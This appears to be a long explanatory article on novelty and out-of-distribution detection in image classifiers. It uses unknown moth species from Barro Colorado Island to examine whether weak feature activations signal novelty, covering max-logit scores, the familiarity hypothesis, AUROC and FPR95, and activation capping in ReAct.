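# Can an AI agent recognize inputs outside everything it was built to represent?

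## What it means for an input to fall outside what a system represents

Novelty detection is the task of telling whether an input belongs to a kind that was in a system's training data. It matters because a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, assigns one of those classes to any input. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on photographs of 636 moth species from Central America and tested them on 197 photographs that its team had collected on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. These showed 133 species missing from the training data, so any species the classifiers named would be wrong. Of the 133 species, 59 are probably unknown to science: their DNA differs by more than 1.5% from the nearest record in a reference database, a common cut-off between sibling species.

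A useful system would set such a moth aside for a taxonomist. It might identify the moth as new by counting how many of the patterns its network learned in training are active. A moth of an unknown species should activate fewer of them than a familiar moth does. The question is whether a low count is a reliable sign of novelty, and whether an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as giving answers) should hand the decision to someone else when the count is low.

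"New" here means new to the system. *TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025), which tests image-reading language models on rare insects, points out that a species can be absent from a model's training data even though some entomologist could name it. This is probably true of most of the 133 species from Barro Colorado Island.

Several research fields study this problem under different names. Open-set recognition means classifying known classes correctly while rejecting inputs from unknown ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is broader and covers any input drawn from a different source than the training data. Novelty detection, in its narrow sense, is the extreme case with a single known class. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers still use these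 names interchangeably.

### Features, logits and probabilities

Suppose a network has four features, which are patterns it has learned to respond to: an eyespot on the wing, a tail on the hindwing, a white band and a scalloped fringe. The network's encoder turns a photograph into four activations, numbers that measure how strongly the network responds to each feature. Species A has the eyespot and the tail, and species B has the band and the fringe.

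The network then gives each species a raw score, or logit, which is a weighted sum of the activations. If the weights are 1 for a species' own two features and 0 for the others, the logit for A is the eyespot activation plus the tail activation, and the logit for B is the band activation plus the fringe activation. A clear photograph of A with activations 3, 3, 0 and 0 gets a logit of 6 for A and 0 for B.

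The last step, called softmax, converts logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so the probability of A is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁰), or 99.8%. The result depends only on the difference between the logits, so scores of 106 and 100 would also give 99.8%. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for "neither".

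The feature norm also matters for silence because it measures total response. It is the length of the whole vector of activations (the square root of the sum of their squares). For the clear photograph of A, it is √18, about 4.2. Here are six photographs as this network would encode them.

| Photograph | Eyespot, tail, band, fringe | Feature norm | Logits for A and B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
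| Species A, clear | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 4.2 | 6 and 0 | 99.8% |
| Unknown moth with faint traces of A's markings | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 1 and 0 | 73% |
| Unknown moth with A's eyespot and B's band | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 4.2 | 3 and 3 | 50% |
| Unknown moth with all of A's markings and a metallic patch | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 4.2 | 6 and 0 | 99.8% |
| Species A at an angle from which it could pass for B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 and 3 | 50% |
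| Species A, very dim | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 1 and 0 | 73% |

Real classifiers follow the same steps with many more features. *CUBE* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a recent method for rejecting unknown insects, also computes each logit as a weighted sum of features plus a constant and passes the logits through softmax, but it first rescales the activations to a standard length. In the invented network, rescaling would make the unknown moth with faint markings identical to the clear photograph of A, because the two differ only in total response. Whether a weak response carries any information therefore depends on where in the network one measures it.

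### Three kinds of novelty

The psychologist Amos Tversky supplied the usual vocabulary for comparing things by their features. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated each object as a set of features and made the similarity of object a to object b depend on three groups: the features they share (A ∩ B), those that only a has (A − B) and those that only b has (B − A). His contrast model combines them as

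S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A),

where f measures how prominent a group of features is and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise similarity, and features on one side only lower it. Among block letters, E is more similar to F than to I, since E and F have more strokes in common.

Tversky offered this as a theory of similarity, not as a way to detect novelty. Gummadi, Kent and colleagues (2022) applied it to novelty detection in *SHELS*, where they designed a network that keeps a distinct set of features for each class. On their reading, an observer can recognize something as new because a new feature is present, known features are absent, or features appear in a new combination. They describe the last case as a combination of "known and unknown features", but their own example needs only known ones. A child has learned that a dalmatian has four legs, fur, a tail and spots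 and is medium-sized, and that a horse has four legs, fur and a tail and is large. The child then meets a cow that is large and has spots. The child knows both features but has never met them in one animal.

An absence signal works best when the input lacks features the system knows. If the unknown moth has only traces of the eyespot and the tail, both activations drop, and so does every measure built on them. In the table, the feature norm falls from 4.2 to 0.7 and the highest logit from 6 to 1.

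A new combination of known features is harder to detect, and whether anything counts as absent depends on what the input is compared with. The moth with A's eyespot and B's band has a feature norm of 4.2, the same as a familiar moth, so total response does not distinguish the two. But the features for A's tail and B's fringe do not respond, so something is missing relative to each class, and the highest logit falls to 3. An absence signal could in principle catch the moth if it compares the input with what each known class normally activates.

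A network fails to detect a new feature unless the feature covers or displaces a known one. No unit in the network responds to the metallic patch, and the moth otherwise matches species A, so it produces the same activations as an ordinary A. Tversky remarked that people compile a limited list of relevant features for the task at hand. A person looking at the moth can add "metallic patch" to that list on the spot, but a network cannot add features after its training has ended.

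Basset, Lamarre and colleagues (2025) compared 22 groups of insects on Barro Colorado Island for cryptic species, which they define as species that look the same as a sister species from the outside but have a different DNA barcode. No detector that works from photographs can flag such an insect by its appearance, whichever features it has learned, because there is no visible difference to encode.

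### What novelty gets confused with

Three other conditions can produce the same symptoms as novelty, such as a low probability, a weak response or a wrong answer. Each needs a different remedy.

The first is difficulty. Some familiar inputs are ambiguous enough that an honest observer would hesitate over them. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on handwritten digits, along with added images that could pass for more than one digit, and then showed them pictures of clothing. The ambiguous digits were hard but familiar, while the clothing was novel. The paper measured doubt by the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is highest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes. Entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, as it should be. For the clothing it could be high, low or anything between, and it varied from one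 network to the next even when the training data were the same. A threshold on entropy would therefore pick out the ambiguous digits but would not reliably detect the clothing.

Mukhoti and colleagues also define the two conditions by whether uncertainty falls once the input joins the training data. Uncertainty due to novelty (epistemic uncertainty) falls, while uncertainty due to ambiguity (aleatoric uncertainty) doesn't, because a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 stays halfway however many of them one collects. A central criticism of logit-based detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is that they confuse doubt about which known label applies with doubt about whether any of them does. The two are easy to confuse in the invented network, where the awkwardly angled photograph of A and the unknown moth with the eyespot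 and band both get logits of 3 and 3 and differ only in the pattern underneath.

A degraded input can still belong to a class the system knows. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) describes a classifier trained on daylight photographs of animals that then receives infrared images taken at night. The images look nothing like the training data, but the animals belong to known species, and an open-set system should still name them. Researchers call this a covariate shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines a covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels the same, and a semantic shift as the introduction of classes absent from training. The same paper lists cleaning up the input, discarding it and retraining the model as possible responses. Noise and a new species would call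 for different responses.

Existing detectors tend to miss this distinction. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), leading methods of the time relied so heavily on covariate shift that they could easily mistake altered images of familiar classes for novel ones. A simple statistical model of low-level image properties could detect covariate shift almost perfectly without identifying what the image showed. An absence signal is open to the same mistake, because a very dim photograph of species A produces the same activations as an unknown moth with faint markings. Handing over the dim photograph may still be sensible if the classifier can no longer name the moth, but a better lamp would fix that problem without helping the classifier name the unknown species.

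The remaining condition is ignorance of a fact about a familiar subject. Suppose a system easily identifies a common moth, and a user asks how many of them flew on Barro Colorado Island last June. All the system's features for the moth respond strongly, but those responses don't indicate that the system lacks the answer.

The results in *TerraIncognita* come close to measuring ignorance of a fact. Chiranjeevi and colleagues showed models from early 2025 clear photographs of 100 species that the models had probably seen in training, and asked for the order, family, genus and species of each, or "Unknown". OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 100 for order, the level that separates beetles from moths, but about 44 for family, 8 for genus and 0 for species. It recognized the general kind of insect but could not name the species. The scores don't show whether it lacked the name or failed to detect the feature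 that distinguishes the species from its relatives, and only the first is strictly ignorance of a fact.

### Near and far, and how to score a detector

Novel inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a wolf is a near-OOD input and an airplane is a far-OOD input. Distance can be measured more finely for biological classes. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) counts the steps in the taxonomic tree between a novel class and the known ones. It uses the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of models to mistake very similar novel classes for known ones with high confidence.

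A detector scores each input and compares that score with a threshold. Counting only the novel inputs it catches would reward a detector that rejects everything. In *TerraIncognita*, Claude 3 Opus earned 88% on novel insects, where the right response was to abstain, and 0% on known ones, where it had to name a species to get credit. Researchers mostly use two measures that account for performance on both novel and known inputs.

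AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector ranks a random novel input as more novel than a random familiar one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and random guessing gets 50%. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better. Unlike AUROC, which summarizes the whole ranking, FPR95 describes performance at a single threshold.

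In a hypothetical test, a detector treats a low maximum logit as a sign of novelty and scores 20 familiar photographs and 5 of unknown moths. Of the familiar photographs, 15 have a maximum logit of 8, four have 4 and one has 2. The moth photographs have 1, 1, 3, 5 and 9. Pairing each moth with each familiar photograph gives 100 pairs, and the detector ranks a pair correctly when the moth has the lower logit. It correctly ranks all 20 pairs for each moth at 1, 19 for the moth at 3, 15 for the moth at 5 and none for the moth at 9. That makes 74 correct pairs, an AUROC of 74%.

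FPR95 uses the threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 familiar photographs, which here means accepting any logit of 4 or more. That threshold also accepts two of the five moths, those with logits of 5 and 9, so FPR95 is 40%. One measure can also change without the other. If the last moth had a logit of 7 instead of 9, AUROC would rise to 89% and FPR95 would stay at 40%.

Published values of FPR95 are easy to misread because papers differ on which class counts as "positive". If novel inputs are positive, FPR95 can mean the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the novel ones. In the example, that requires catching all five moths, which takes a threshold above 9 and flags all 20 familiar photographs, so the same scores then give an FPR95 of 100%. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by stating that novel species are positive and reporting the share of them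 caught when at most 5% of known species are wrongly flagged (60% in the example). Tan and colleagues report an FPR95 of 16.1% on the Barro Colorado photographs without saying which class is positive. Their AUROC of 96.1% is not ambiguous in this way, since swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

Chen and colleagues found that novel inputs are harder to detect when they are closer to what the classifier was trained on. They built three test sets for each region: moths from the same area, moths from Australia, and arthropods other than moths. With the highest softmax probability as the score, the classifier for northeastern North America reached an AUROC of 86.7% on local moths, 93.6% on Australian moths and 94.3% on the other arthropods. To check that the signal came from the insect itself, they masked the moth in a subset of images from Central America, leaving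 only the background and the silhouette. The AUROC fell from 80.0% to 46.6%, which is about chance.

Neither measure gives a higher score to a detector that copes with a degraded familiar input. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) points out that AUROC doesn't measure whether the model can still classify reliably under a shift. The paper proposes counting correct outcomes instead, which include naming a familiar animal in a strange image and rejecting an animal whose correct name isn't on the list.

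### The argument from silence to deference

An agent defers when it passes a decision to a person or another system instead of acting on its own judgment. The argument that an agent should defer when none of its features activate has four premises.

1. Novel inputs activate learned features less than familiar inputs do. The familiarity hypothesis, the claim that deep open-set detectors work by noticing missing familiar features and not by noticing new ones, depends on a difference of this kind.
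2. The features keep enough information to tell novel inputs from familiar ones. Whatever makes an input new has to leave some trace in the activations, or no rule for reading them can recover it.
3. A threshold set on familiar data alone gives tolerable numbers of misses and false alarms. The designer has no sample of the novelty to come and must choose the cut-off without one, as with vigilance, the minimum match that adaptive resonance theory (an older family of neural-network models) requires between an input and a stored template.
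4. The agent acts on the signal, and deferring then does better than proceeding. The signal has to change what the agent does, and whoever receives the decision has to handle it well enough to repay the delay and the cost of asking. For the moths of Barro Colorado Island the recipient is a taxonomist, and there are few of them.

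## Detecting novelty by missing familiar features

In ordinary tables of measurements, novelty detection is largely a search for outliers. A botanist who has measured only two kinds of iris, versicolor and virginica, would notice a setosa flower at once because its petals are much shorter. This works because petal length was already one of the measurements. In a deep network, the measurements are the features, and training shapes them to separate the classes in the training data, so a new class may not stand out on any of them. Classifiers still detect new classes better than chance. If the first premise is right, one reason is that a novel input activates the learned features less than a familiar one does.

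### The largest logit as a novelty score

The simplest way to detect a weak response uses only the classifier itself. It takes the highest logit, called the max-logit score, and rejects the input if that score falls below a threshold. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) proposed this score to replace the field's standard baseline, the highest softmax probability.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a familiar moth with logits of 6 and 0 and an unknown one with logits of 2 and −4 both get a top probability of 99.8%. Comparing their highest logits, 6 and 2, still distinguishes them.

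Vaze and colleagues traced this difference in level to the way classifiers learn. Training minimizes a loss, which for a single photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If a photograph of species A gets logits of 1 for A and 0 for B, the loss is 0.31. Multiplying every activation by six changes the logits to 6 and 0 and cuts the loss to 0.002. But if the network misclassifies the photograph, with logits of 0 for A and 1 for B, the same scaling raises the loss from 1.3 to 6.0. Training therefore lengthens the feature vectors of images the network classifies correctly and limits the length of those of difficult images.

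To find out where novel images end up, they trained a small network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tracked the feature norm on test images from known and unknown classes. Both groups started with similar norms, but the norm grew much more for the known classes during training. The loss explains only why difficult training images get short feature vectors. Extending that explanation to unknown classes assumes that the network treats them like difficult images. The measurements support this assumption for this dataset.

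On six standard benchmarks, the max-logit score combined with better training reached an average AUROC 15.6 points above the published softmax baseline. Most of that gain came from the training, since switching from softmax to logits added only about 1.7 points on average when both had the same training. The hardest benchmark was TinyImageNet, where the network learns 20 classes of small photographs and must reject 180 others. Longer training, more varied image distortions and a few other changes raised accuracy on the known classes from 64.3% to 84.2%, and the max-logit AUROC rose with it, from 69.6% to 83.0%.

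Across the benchmarks, accuracy on known classes correlated with AUROC at 0.95. Among architectures trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection, the correlation was 0.88 when the new classes were close to the known ones and 0.63 when they were remote. Vaze and colleagues asked whether open-set recognition needs anything more than a good classifier, and concluded that they had too little evidence to say that it does.

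Their results on birds fit the idea that shared features cause the misses. They trained a network on 100 species and sorted 100 others by how closely their labeled attributes, such as bill shape and breast color, matched those of the known species. The AUROC was 88.3% for the least similar species and 79.3% for the rest. But nearly any account of novelty detection would predict such a drop, so it is weak evidence about which features the score depends on.

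### Why missing features lower the score

In 2022 the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain the success of the max-logit score. It holds that the score detects novel inputs mainly by the absence of familiar features, and much less by the presence of new ones.

Their argument starts from the logit of class k, ℓₖ = Σⱼ wₖⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ is the activation of feature j and wₖⱼ is its weight for that class.

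Suppose each feature has a positive activation when a certain pattern is in the image and zero activation when it isn't. A familiar object activates several features with positive weights for its class, and their contributions add up to a high logit. A novel object has fewer of the patterns that matter to any known class, so it activates fewer of these features and even its highest logit is low.

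In this example, a known class has four features with weights 1, 1, 0.5 and −1, so the fourth feature counts against the class. This class also has the highest logit for each of the following inputs.

| Input | Activations | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar object | 3, 2, 2, 0 | 3 + 2 + 1 − 0 = 6 |
| Novel object | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 + 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5 |
| Familiar object, half hidden | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 0 = 2 |
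| Novel object with all the familiar features and one that counts against the class | 3, 2, 2, 4 | 3 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 2 |

A threshold of 3 accepts the familiar object and rejects the other three. The first novel object scores 4.5 less than the familiar one, entirely because of weaker responses. The first and second features each account for 2 points of the difference, and the third accounts for 0.5. The object in the last row is rejected because a feature that the class normally lacks is active, even though no familiar feature is missing. Either cause can lower the score, so the familiarity hypothesis is an empirical claim about which one dominates in trained networks.

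### Counting features and blurring objects

Dietterich and Guyer first counted the strongly activated features in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested on all ten. Images from the known classes averaged about 10 features with activations above 1, while images from the new classes averaged about 6. The gap held at every threshold except the very lowest. Shorter feature vectors are therefore associated with fewer strong activations. The hypothesis is about features of the object, but a count doesn't show whether the missing features describe the object or its background.

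To separate the two, they used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs that comes with the outline of each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including birds, dogs and trains, and held out seven others as novel, including cats, cars and sofas. They then made a copy of each photograph with the object heavily blurred and the background unchanged. A feature was responding to the presence of something on the object if blurring the objects in a class lowered its activation on average, and to an absence if blurring raised it. A network can build an absence feature by subtracting a detector's activation from a constant.

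Features fall into four types, depending on how blurring affects them and whether their weight is positive or negative. The last column of the table shows how much each type lowered the logit in the novel photograph with the lowest max-logit score, compared with the average for familiar photographs of the predicted class.

| Feature type | Effect of blurring on activation | Weight for the class | Drop in logit |
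|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | 6.23 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | 1.11 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | 0.13 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | 0.05 |

The drops add up to about 7.5, and 83% of that comes from positive presence features, which normally respond to the object and count in favor of the class. Across all 857 novel photographs, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the photographs where the signal of novelty was weakest, they contributed more to the logit than in an average familiar photograph, which made those novel objects look familiar.

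This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but the detector it explains was weak, with an AUROC of 67.1% on these photographs. The method also leaves the object's outline intact, so it can overlook features that respond only to shape. More fundamentally, it can only divide the drop among features the network has. It shows that missing familiar features matter more than unexpected ones from the same set, but not how a network would behave if it also had features for the novel patterns. Dietterich and Guyer compare this limit to that of kittens raised among lines of a single orientation.

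### Relevant features and extra classes

Dietterich and Guyer also used the hypothesis to predict that the max-logit score would work better than the Mahalanobis method, a well-known alternative. The max-logit score weighs features by their relevance to each class. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an input's feature vector lies from the average vector of the nearest class. It adjusts for how much the features vary in the training data, but it makes the same adjustment for every class, so features irrelevant to a class can still affect the distance. On CIFAR-10, the max-logit score had an AUROC of 88.3%, against 59.7% for the Mahalanobis method, and it led by at least 18 points in each of four other comparisons.

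The gap may instead come from a flaw in the plain Mahalanobis distance. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that this distance depends so heavily on the norm of the feature vector that novel inputs with small norms can pass as familiar, and that rescaling the vectors greatly improves detection. If so, the 2022 comparison is weaker evidence for the value of class-specific weights.

DICE, another detector in the same comparison, provides clearer evidence. It discards 90% of the logit weights, including all the negative ones, and keeps those that contribute most to each class's logit on familiar images. Its AUROC stayed within 5 points of the max-logit score's in all five comparisons, which suggests that little of the signal depends on features that lower a class's logit.

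If missing features signal novelty, a network with more specific features should detect novelty better. To test this, Dietterich and Guyer drew 10 known and 10 novel classes at random from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They trained one network on the 10 known classes and another on those plus the remaining 80. For both networks, they scored each image by its highest logit among the 10 known classes. The extra classes raised the average AUROC over five random splits from 75.7% to 88.6%.

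They also checked whether the features had become more specialized. They counted a feature as active on an image when its activation was among the top 40% of all activations on familiar test images. In the network with 10 classes, most features were active on 30% to 50% of those images, and every feature was active on at least 20%. The features varied much more in the network with 90 classes, where five were active on at most 2% of the images and 20 were active on at least 70%. Novel images still activated fewer features than familiar ones.

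The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if the extra data were less similar to the novel classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* examined a related technique called outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to assign equal probability to every class when given example outliers. The technique worked best on small benchmarks and poorly on large ones. The paper attributes much of its earlier success to overlap between the training and test outliers. Dietterich and Guyer took their 80 extra classes from the same collection as the novel ones, so part of their improvement may have a similar cause.

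### Hidden objects and crowded pictures

A detector that relies on missing features should raise a false alarm whenever familiar features disappear for some other reason. For example, a leaf lying across the wings of a common moth could cause one. In the worked example, the half-hidden familiar object scores 2 and the novel object scores 1.5, so a threshold that accepts the first and rejects the second would have to fall in the narrow range between them.

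Dietterich and Guyer treated their blurred photographs as an extreme form of occlusion. The max-logit score separated sharp familiar objects from sharp novel ones with an AUROC of 67.1%, but this fell to 54.0% (95% confidence interval 50.9% to 57.1%) when they blurred only the familiar objects. With a ranking this close to chance, any threshold must either reject a large share of the blurred familiar objects or accept a large share of the novel ones. Real occlusion might lower the AUROC more or less than blurring does, because an object such as a leaf adds its own patterns to the image, while blurring only removes detail.

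A familiar object in the same picture causes the opposite error. Suppose each feature's activation is its strongest response anywhere in the picture. If a familiar object has activations 3, 2, 2 and 0 and a novel one has 1, 0, 1 and 0, the whole picture has activations 3, 2, 2 and 0. The logit is 6, the same as it would be without the novel object. Dietterich and Guyer derived this failure from the hypothesis but did not test it, and they had removed photographs with several kinds of object from their PASCAL data.

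For crowded pictures, they suggest running an object detector first and scoring each object separately. An unknown moth on a sheet covered with common ones would then get its own score. This works only if the detector picks out the unknown moth, which it may not do if it, too, has learned only from familiar objects.

Their more ambitious proposal addresses that problem by training a detector for "interesting image content" of any kind and treating a region as possibly novel if it is interesting but activates fewer learned features than expected. Such a detector could distinguish an unrecognized object from an empty patch of background, which might also activate few features. It wouldn't resolve the case of the half-hidden moth, which is also interesting and activates too few features. Dietterich and Guyer suggested the idea as a direction for research and did not build it.

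Dietterich and Guyer predicted that an attacker could also hide a novel object by making small changes to an image's pixels, since these could easily raise a logit. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that such scores are very easy to raise.

### Later tests

The hypothesis has since become a standard description of how these detectors work. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) write in *COSTARR* that existing open-set methods rely on it. The evidence that novel inputs produce a weak response is stronger than the evidence that missing familiar features explain it.

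*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) varied how familiar the novel images looked. In one experiment, the known classes were handwritten digits, and the novel images were either other handwritten characters or noise. In another, the known classes came from CIFAR-10, and the novel images came from other collections and were either resized, which keeps their overall structure, or cropped, which disrupts it. The noise and the cropped images, which had less familiar content, were easier to detect. These results fit the hypothesis, as the paper says, but a detector that responded to new features would probably also reject noise more easily than letters, so the experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

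*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compared scores that depend on the length of the feature vector with scores that don't. Those that depend on length, including the max-logit score, tended to do best, and feature vectors were longer for familiar images in both CIFAR-10 and a collection of bird photographs. For an ordinary classifier on the small benchmarks, the average AUROC was only modestly higher with the max-logit score (92.5%) than with the highest softmax probability (91.6%).

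*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers an independent explanation for the weak response. Each layer of a network multiplies its input vector by a set of weights, and training tends to leave those weights sensitive to only a few directions. Familiar inputs lie mostly along these directions, while unusual inputs lie partly outside them and lose strength, a loss that compounds from layer to layer. For example, a layer that adds the first two of three activations turns (2, 2, 0) into 4 but (0, 2, 2) into 2, although both vectors have the same length.

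Kang and colleagues observed this pattern in networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, a smaller share of each feature vector lay along the directions the weights responded to most strongly, and the norms in the later layers shrank. They also proved a version of the result for deep, wide networks of a simplified type, where the weights in each layer respond almost entirely to a single direction. An input whose features miss that direction in any one layer produces an output near zero.

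The remaining output then comes mostly from constants in the network. In tests on eight datasets of images and text, the outputs moved toward the best answer a network could give without using the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. The pattern failed for some inputs, including images altered to cause errors. The study concerns covariate shift, where the correct labels stay valid. A rotated 6 is still a 6, so a weak response indicates an unfamiliar appearance but not necessarily a new class.

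A network's tendency to fall back on a fixed answer when inputs are unfamiliar can make it cautious without an explicit threshold. Kang and colleagues used a task where naming the right one of ten classes earned 1 point, naming a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. Naming a class without looking would lose 3.5 points on average, so the best fixed answer is to abstain. A network trained to predict the points for each option abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because it falls back on the class frequencies, which always favor some class or leave a tie between classes.

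Recent evidence weakens the claim that a better classifier makes a better detector. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on each of 56 networks that shared an architecture and were trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe, and then declined slightly. Some recipes that raise accuracy further, such as training on blends of two images, narrow the range of the highest logits, so familiar and novel inputs overlap more. Krumpl and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the decline because they compared different architectures or tried only a few detectors. The decline is shallow (a correlation of −0.08), so it is a reason to test each network and detector together, not to prefer poor classifiers.

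They also divided the familiar images by whether the network had classified them correctly. With the highest softmax probability as the score, the AUROC was 90.7% when the familiar images were correctly classified and 67.7% when they were misclassified. Detectors that use only the network's output, such as the max-logit score, had the largest gaps between the two groups. A detector called GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, scored 89.7% on both. Low confidence at the output partly reflects how difficult a familiar image is, and a detector that draws on earlier layers can avoid treating that difficulty as novelty.

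A weak response to novel inputs can also be clearer in earlier layers than in the last ones. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the final block of layers in a network trained on CIFAR-10 responded strongly to novel images, while the block before it responded weakly to them and separated them well from familiar ones.

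## Novel inputs that activate features strongly

The strong response that Yu and colleagues found in one block of a small network also occurs in larger networks. Some novel images produce activations well above the range for familiar images, and a network's confidence can keep rising as an input moves away from the training data. Both findings count against the first premise, although they are a bigger problem for some measures of a weak response than for others.

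### A few features that respond too strongly

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, studied ResNet-50, an image classifier, trained on ImageNet. They averaged the activation of each feature in the last layer of features over many images. For familiar images, the averages were nearly the same across features. For wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, in categories that ImageNet lacks, the averages varied widely and a few were very high.

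A few very high activations can outweigh many missing ones. Suppose a class has four features, each with a weight of 1. A familiar object activates them at 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives a logit of 3.5. A novel object activates the first at 3 and the others at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives 3.7. The max-logit score therefore ranks the novel object as more familiar, even though three of its four features are barely active. The feature norm also ranks them wrongly, at 3.0 for the novel object and 1.8 for the familiar one. Counting the activations above 0.5 ranks them correctly, with one for the novel object and four for the familiar one.

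This is why *ReAct* doesn't contradict Dietterich and Guyer, who counted strongly activated features and found fewer of them on novel images. A novel image can activate fewer features and still produce a larger total. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a similar contrast in ResNet-50, where activations on familiar images roughly followed the positive half of a bell curve and those on novel images were closer to the positive half of a Laplacian distribution. For the same spread, a Laplacian has more values near zero and a longer tail of extreme ones. In ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, activations on both kinds of image resembled bell curves, so the long tail isn't common to all architectures.

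*ReAct* caps every activation at a fixed limit. The paper sets the limit at 1.0, which is higher than 90% of activations on familiar images. In the example, the familiar object keeps its logit of 3.5, while the novel object's logit drops from 3.7 to 1.7. Sun and colleagues then scored images with the energy score, a smoothed version of the highest logit (the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit). On the iNaturalist photographs, the cap cut the share of novel images wrongly accepted (FPR95) from 55.7% to 20.4%. The average share over four collections of novel images fell from 58.4% to 31.4%.

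The effect of capping depends on the level of the cap. The 90% setting lowered accuracy on the familiar classes from 75.1% to 73.8%. A designer can avoid this loss by capping activations only for the novelty score and classifying accepted images with the original activations. A cap at the 65% level reduced AUROC to 74.1%, below the uncapped network's 86.2%, because it also removed much of the response to familiar objects. High activations therefore carry information about familiar inputs as well as misleading evidence about novel ones.

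### The batch-normalization account

Sun and colleagues offer "one plausible explanation" for the high activations, which is batch normalization. This common technique keeps activations in a steady range during training. For each unit, the network records the mean and variance of the unit's raw output z over the training images. At test time it computes

γ(z − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β,

where γ and β are learned constants and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The recorded statistics describe familiar images only. Suppose a unit's raw output has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar images. A novel image that produces a raw output of 5 lies six standard deviations above that mean, so the unit's activation is far higher than usual. If raw outputs around 5 are typical of the novel images, statistics recorded on those images would turn the same output into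 an ordinary activation.

To test this, the team replaced the recorded statistics with ones computed from a batch of novel images. The activations became as even as those for familiar images, and AUROC on the iNaturalist photographs rose from 90.0% to 99.6%. The cap reached 96.2%. This is good evidence that mismatched statistics contribute to the effect, but the size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The test treats novel and familiar images differently, so it requires knowing in advance which images are novel, and some of the separation may come from the different treatment.

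Batch normalization also can't be the only cause, because networks trained with weight normalization or group normalization showed similarly uneven activations on novel images. Group normalization computes its statistics from each image, so it has no recorded statistics that could fail to match a novel one. Capping activations lowered the average FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalization and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalization. Sun and colleagues' more general explanation is that training adapts all these networks to familiar data and leaves their response to anything else uncontrolled.

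The benefit of capping also roughly indicates where excessive activations are a serious problem. The cap lowered the energy score's average FPR95 from 35.6% to 32.9% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and from 71.9% to 59.6% for those trained on CIFAR-100. The drop was larger still for ImageNet. Much of the evidence that novel inputs activate features weakly comes from CIFAR-10 and similar collections, where this problem is mildest.

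### Larger and smaller feature norms

Even when a novel input activates a few features excessively, its total response, measured by the feature norm, may be larger or smaller than a familiar input's, and researchers disagree about which is typical. Park and colleagues argued in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) that novel inputs typically have smaller feature norms, as Vaze and colleagues had observed on CIFAR-10. Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein dispute this as a general rule in *Mahalanobis++* and attribute the earlier finding mostly to simple networks and very long training.

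Müller and Hein compared norms across a range of ImageNet classifiers, using NINCO for the novel images. NINCO is a collection of natural photographs chosen to exclude objects from ImageNet classes. These photographs often had larger norms than the familiar ones. This held for networks with and without pretraining on a larger dataset, so features learned from extra classes can't alone explain the larger norms.

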